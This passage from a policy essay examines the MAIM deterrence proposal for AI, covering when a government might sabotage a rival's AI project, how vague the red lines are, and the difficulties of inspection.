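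MAIM addresses the fear of being exploited, since a country could hold back knowing that it could still stop a rival that didn't. It would also make a large lead less valuable, which should appeal to the country that is behind. But rivals may not be equally able to sabotage each other. If American models remain better at hacking, China might have to resort to bombing sooner, and it would be threatening a nuclear power.

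The hardest problem is knowing when to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that domination by a rival would do a government 1,000 units of harm, that an attack would certainly prevent it, and that retaliation would do 200 units of harm. On these numbers, the government should attack once it thinks the rival is more than 20 percent likely to be about to dominate. If it attacked at exactly that point, and its estimates were accurate, four out of five attacks would hit a country that wasn't about to dominate.

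It is also unclear what would count as a bid for domination. One candidate is AI that improves itself, but Amodei says this has already begun, and Z.AI is planning for it too. Supporters can reply that nuclear powers deterred each other even though they left their red lines vague. But a nuclear attack would have been unmistakable, while a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside. Sabotage might also come too late, because destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

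Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest inspections to reassure rivals that a project is harmless. These inspections would need much of the same access to data centres as an agreement to limit training, with the added difficulty that inspectors would collect the locations and weaknesses of possible targets.
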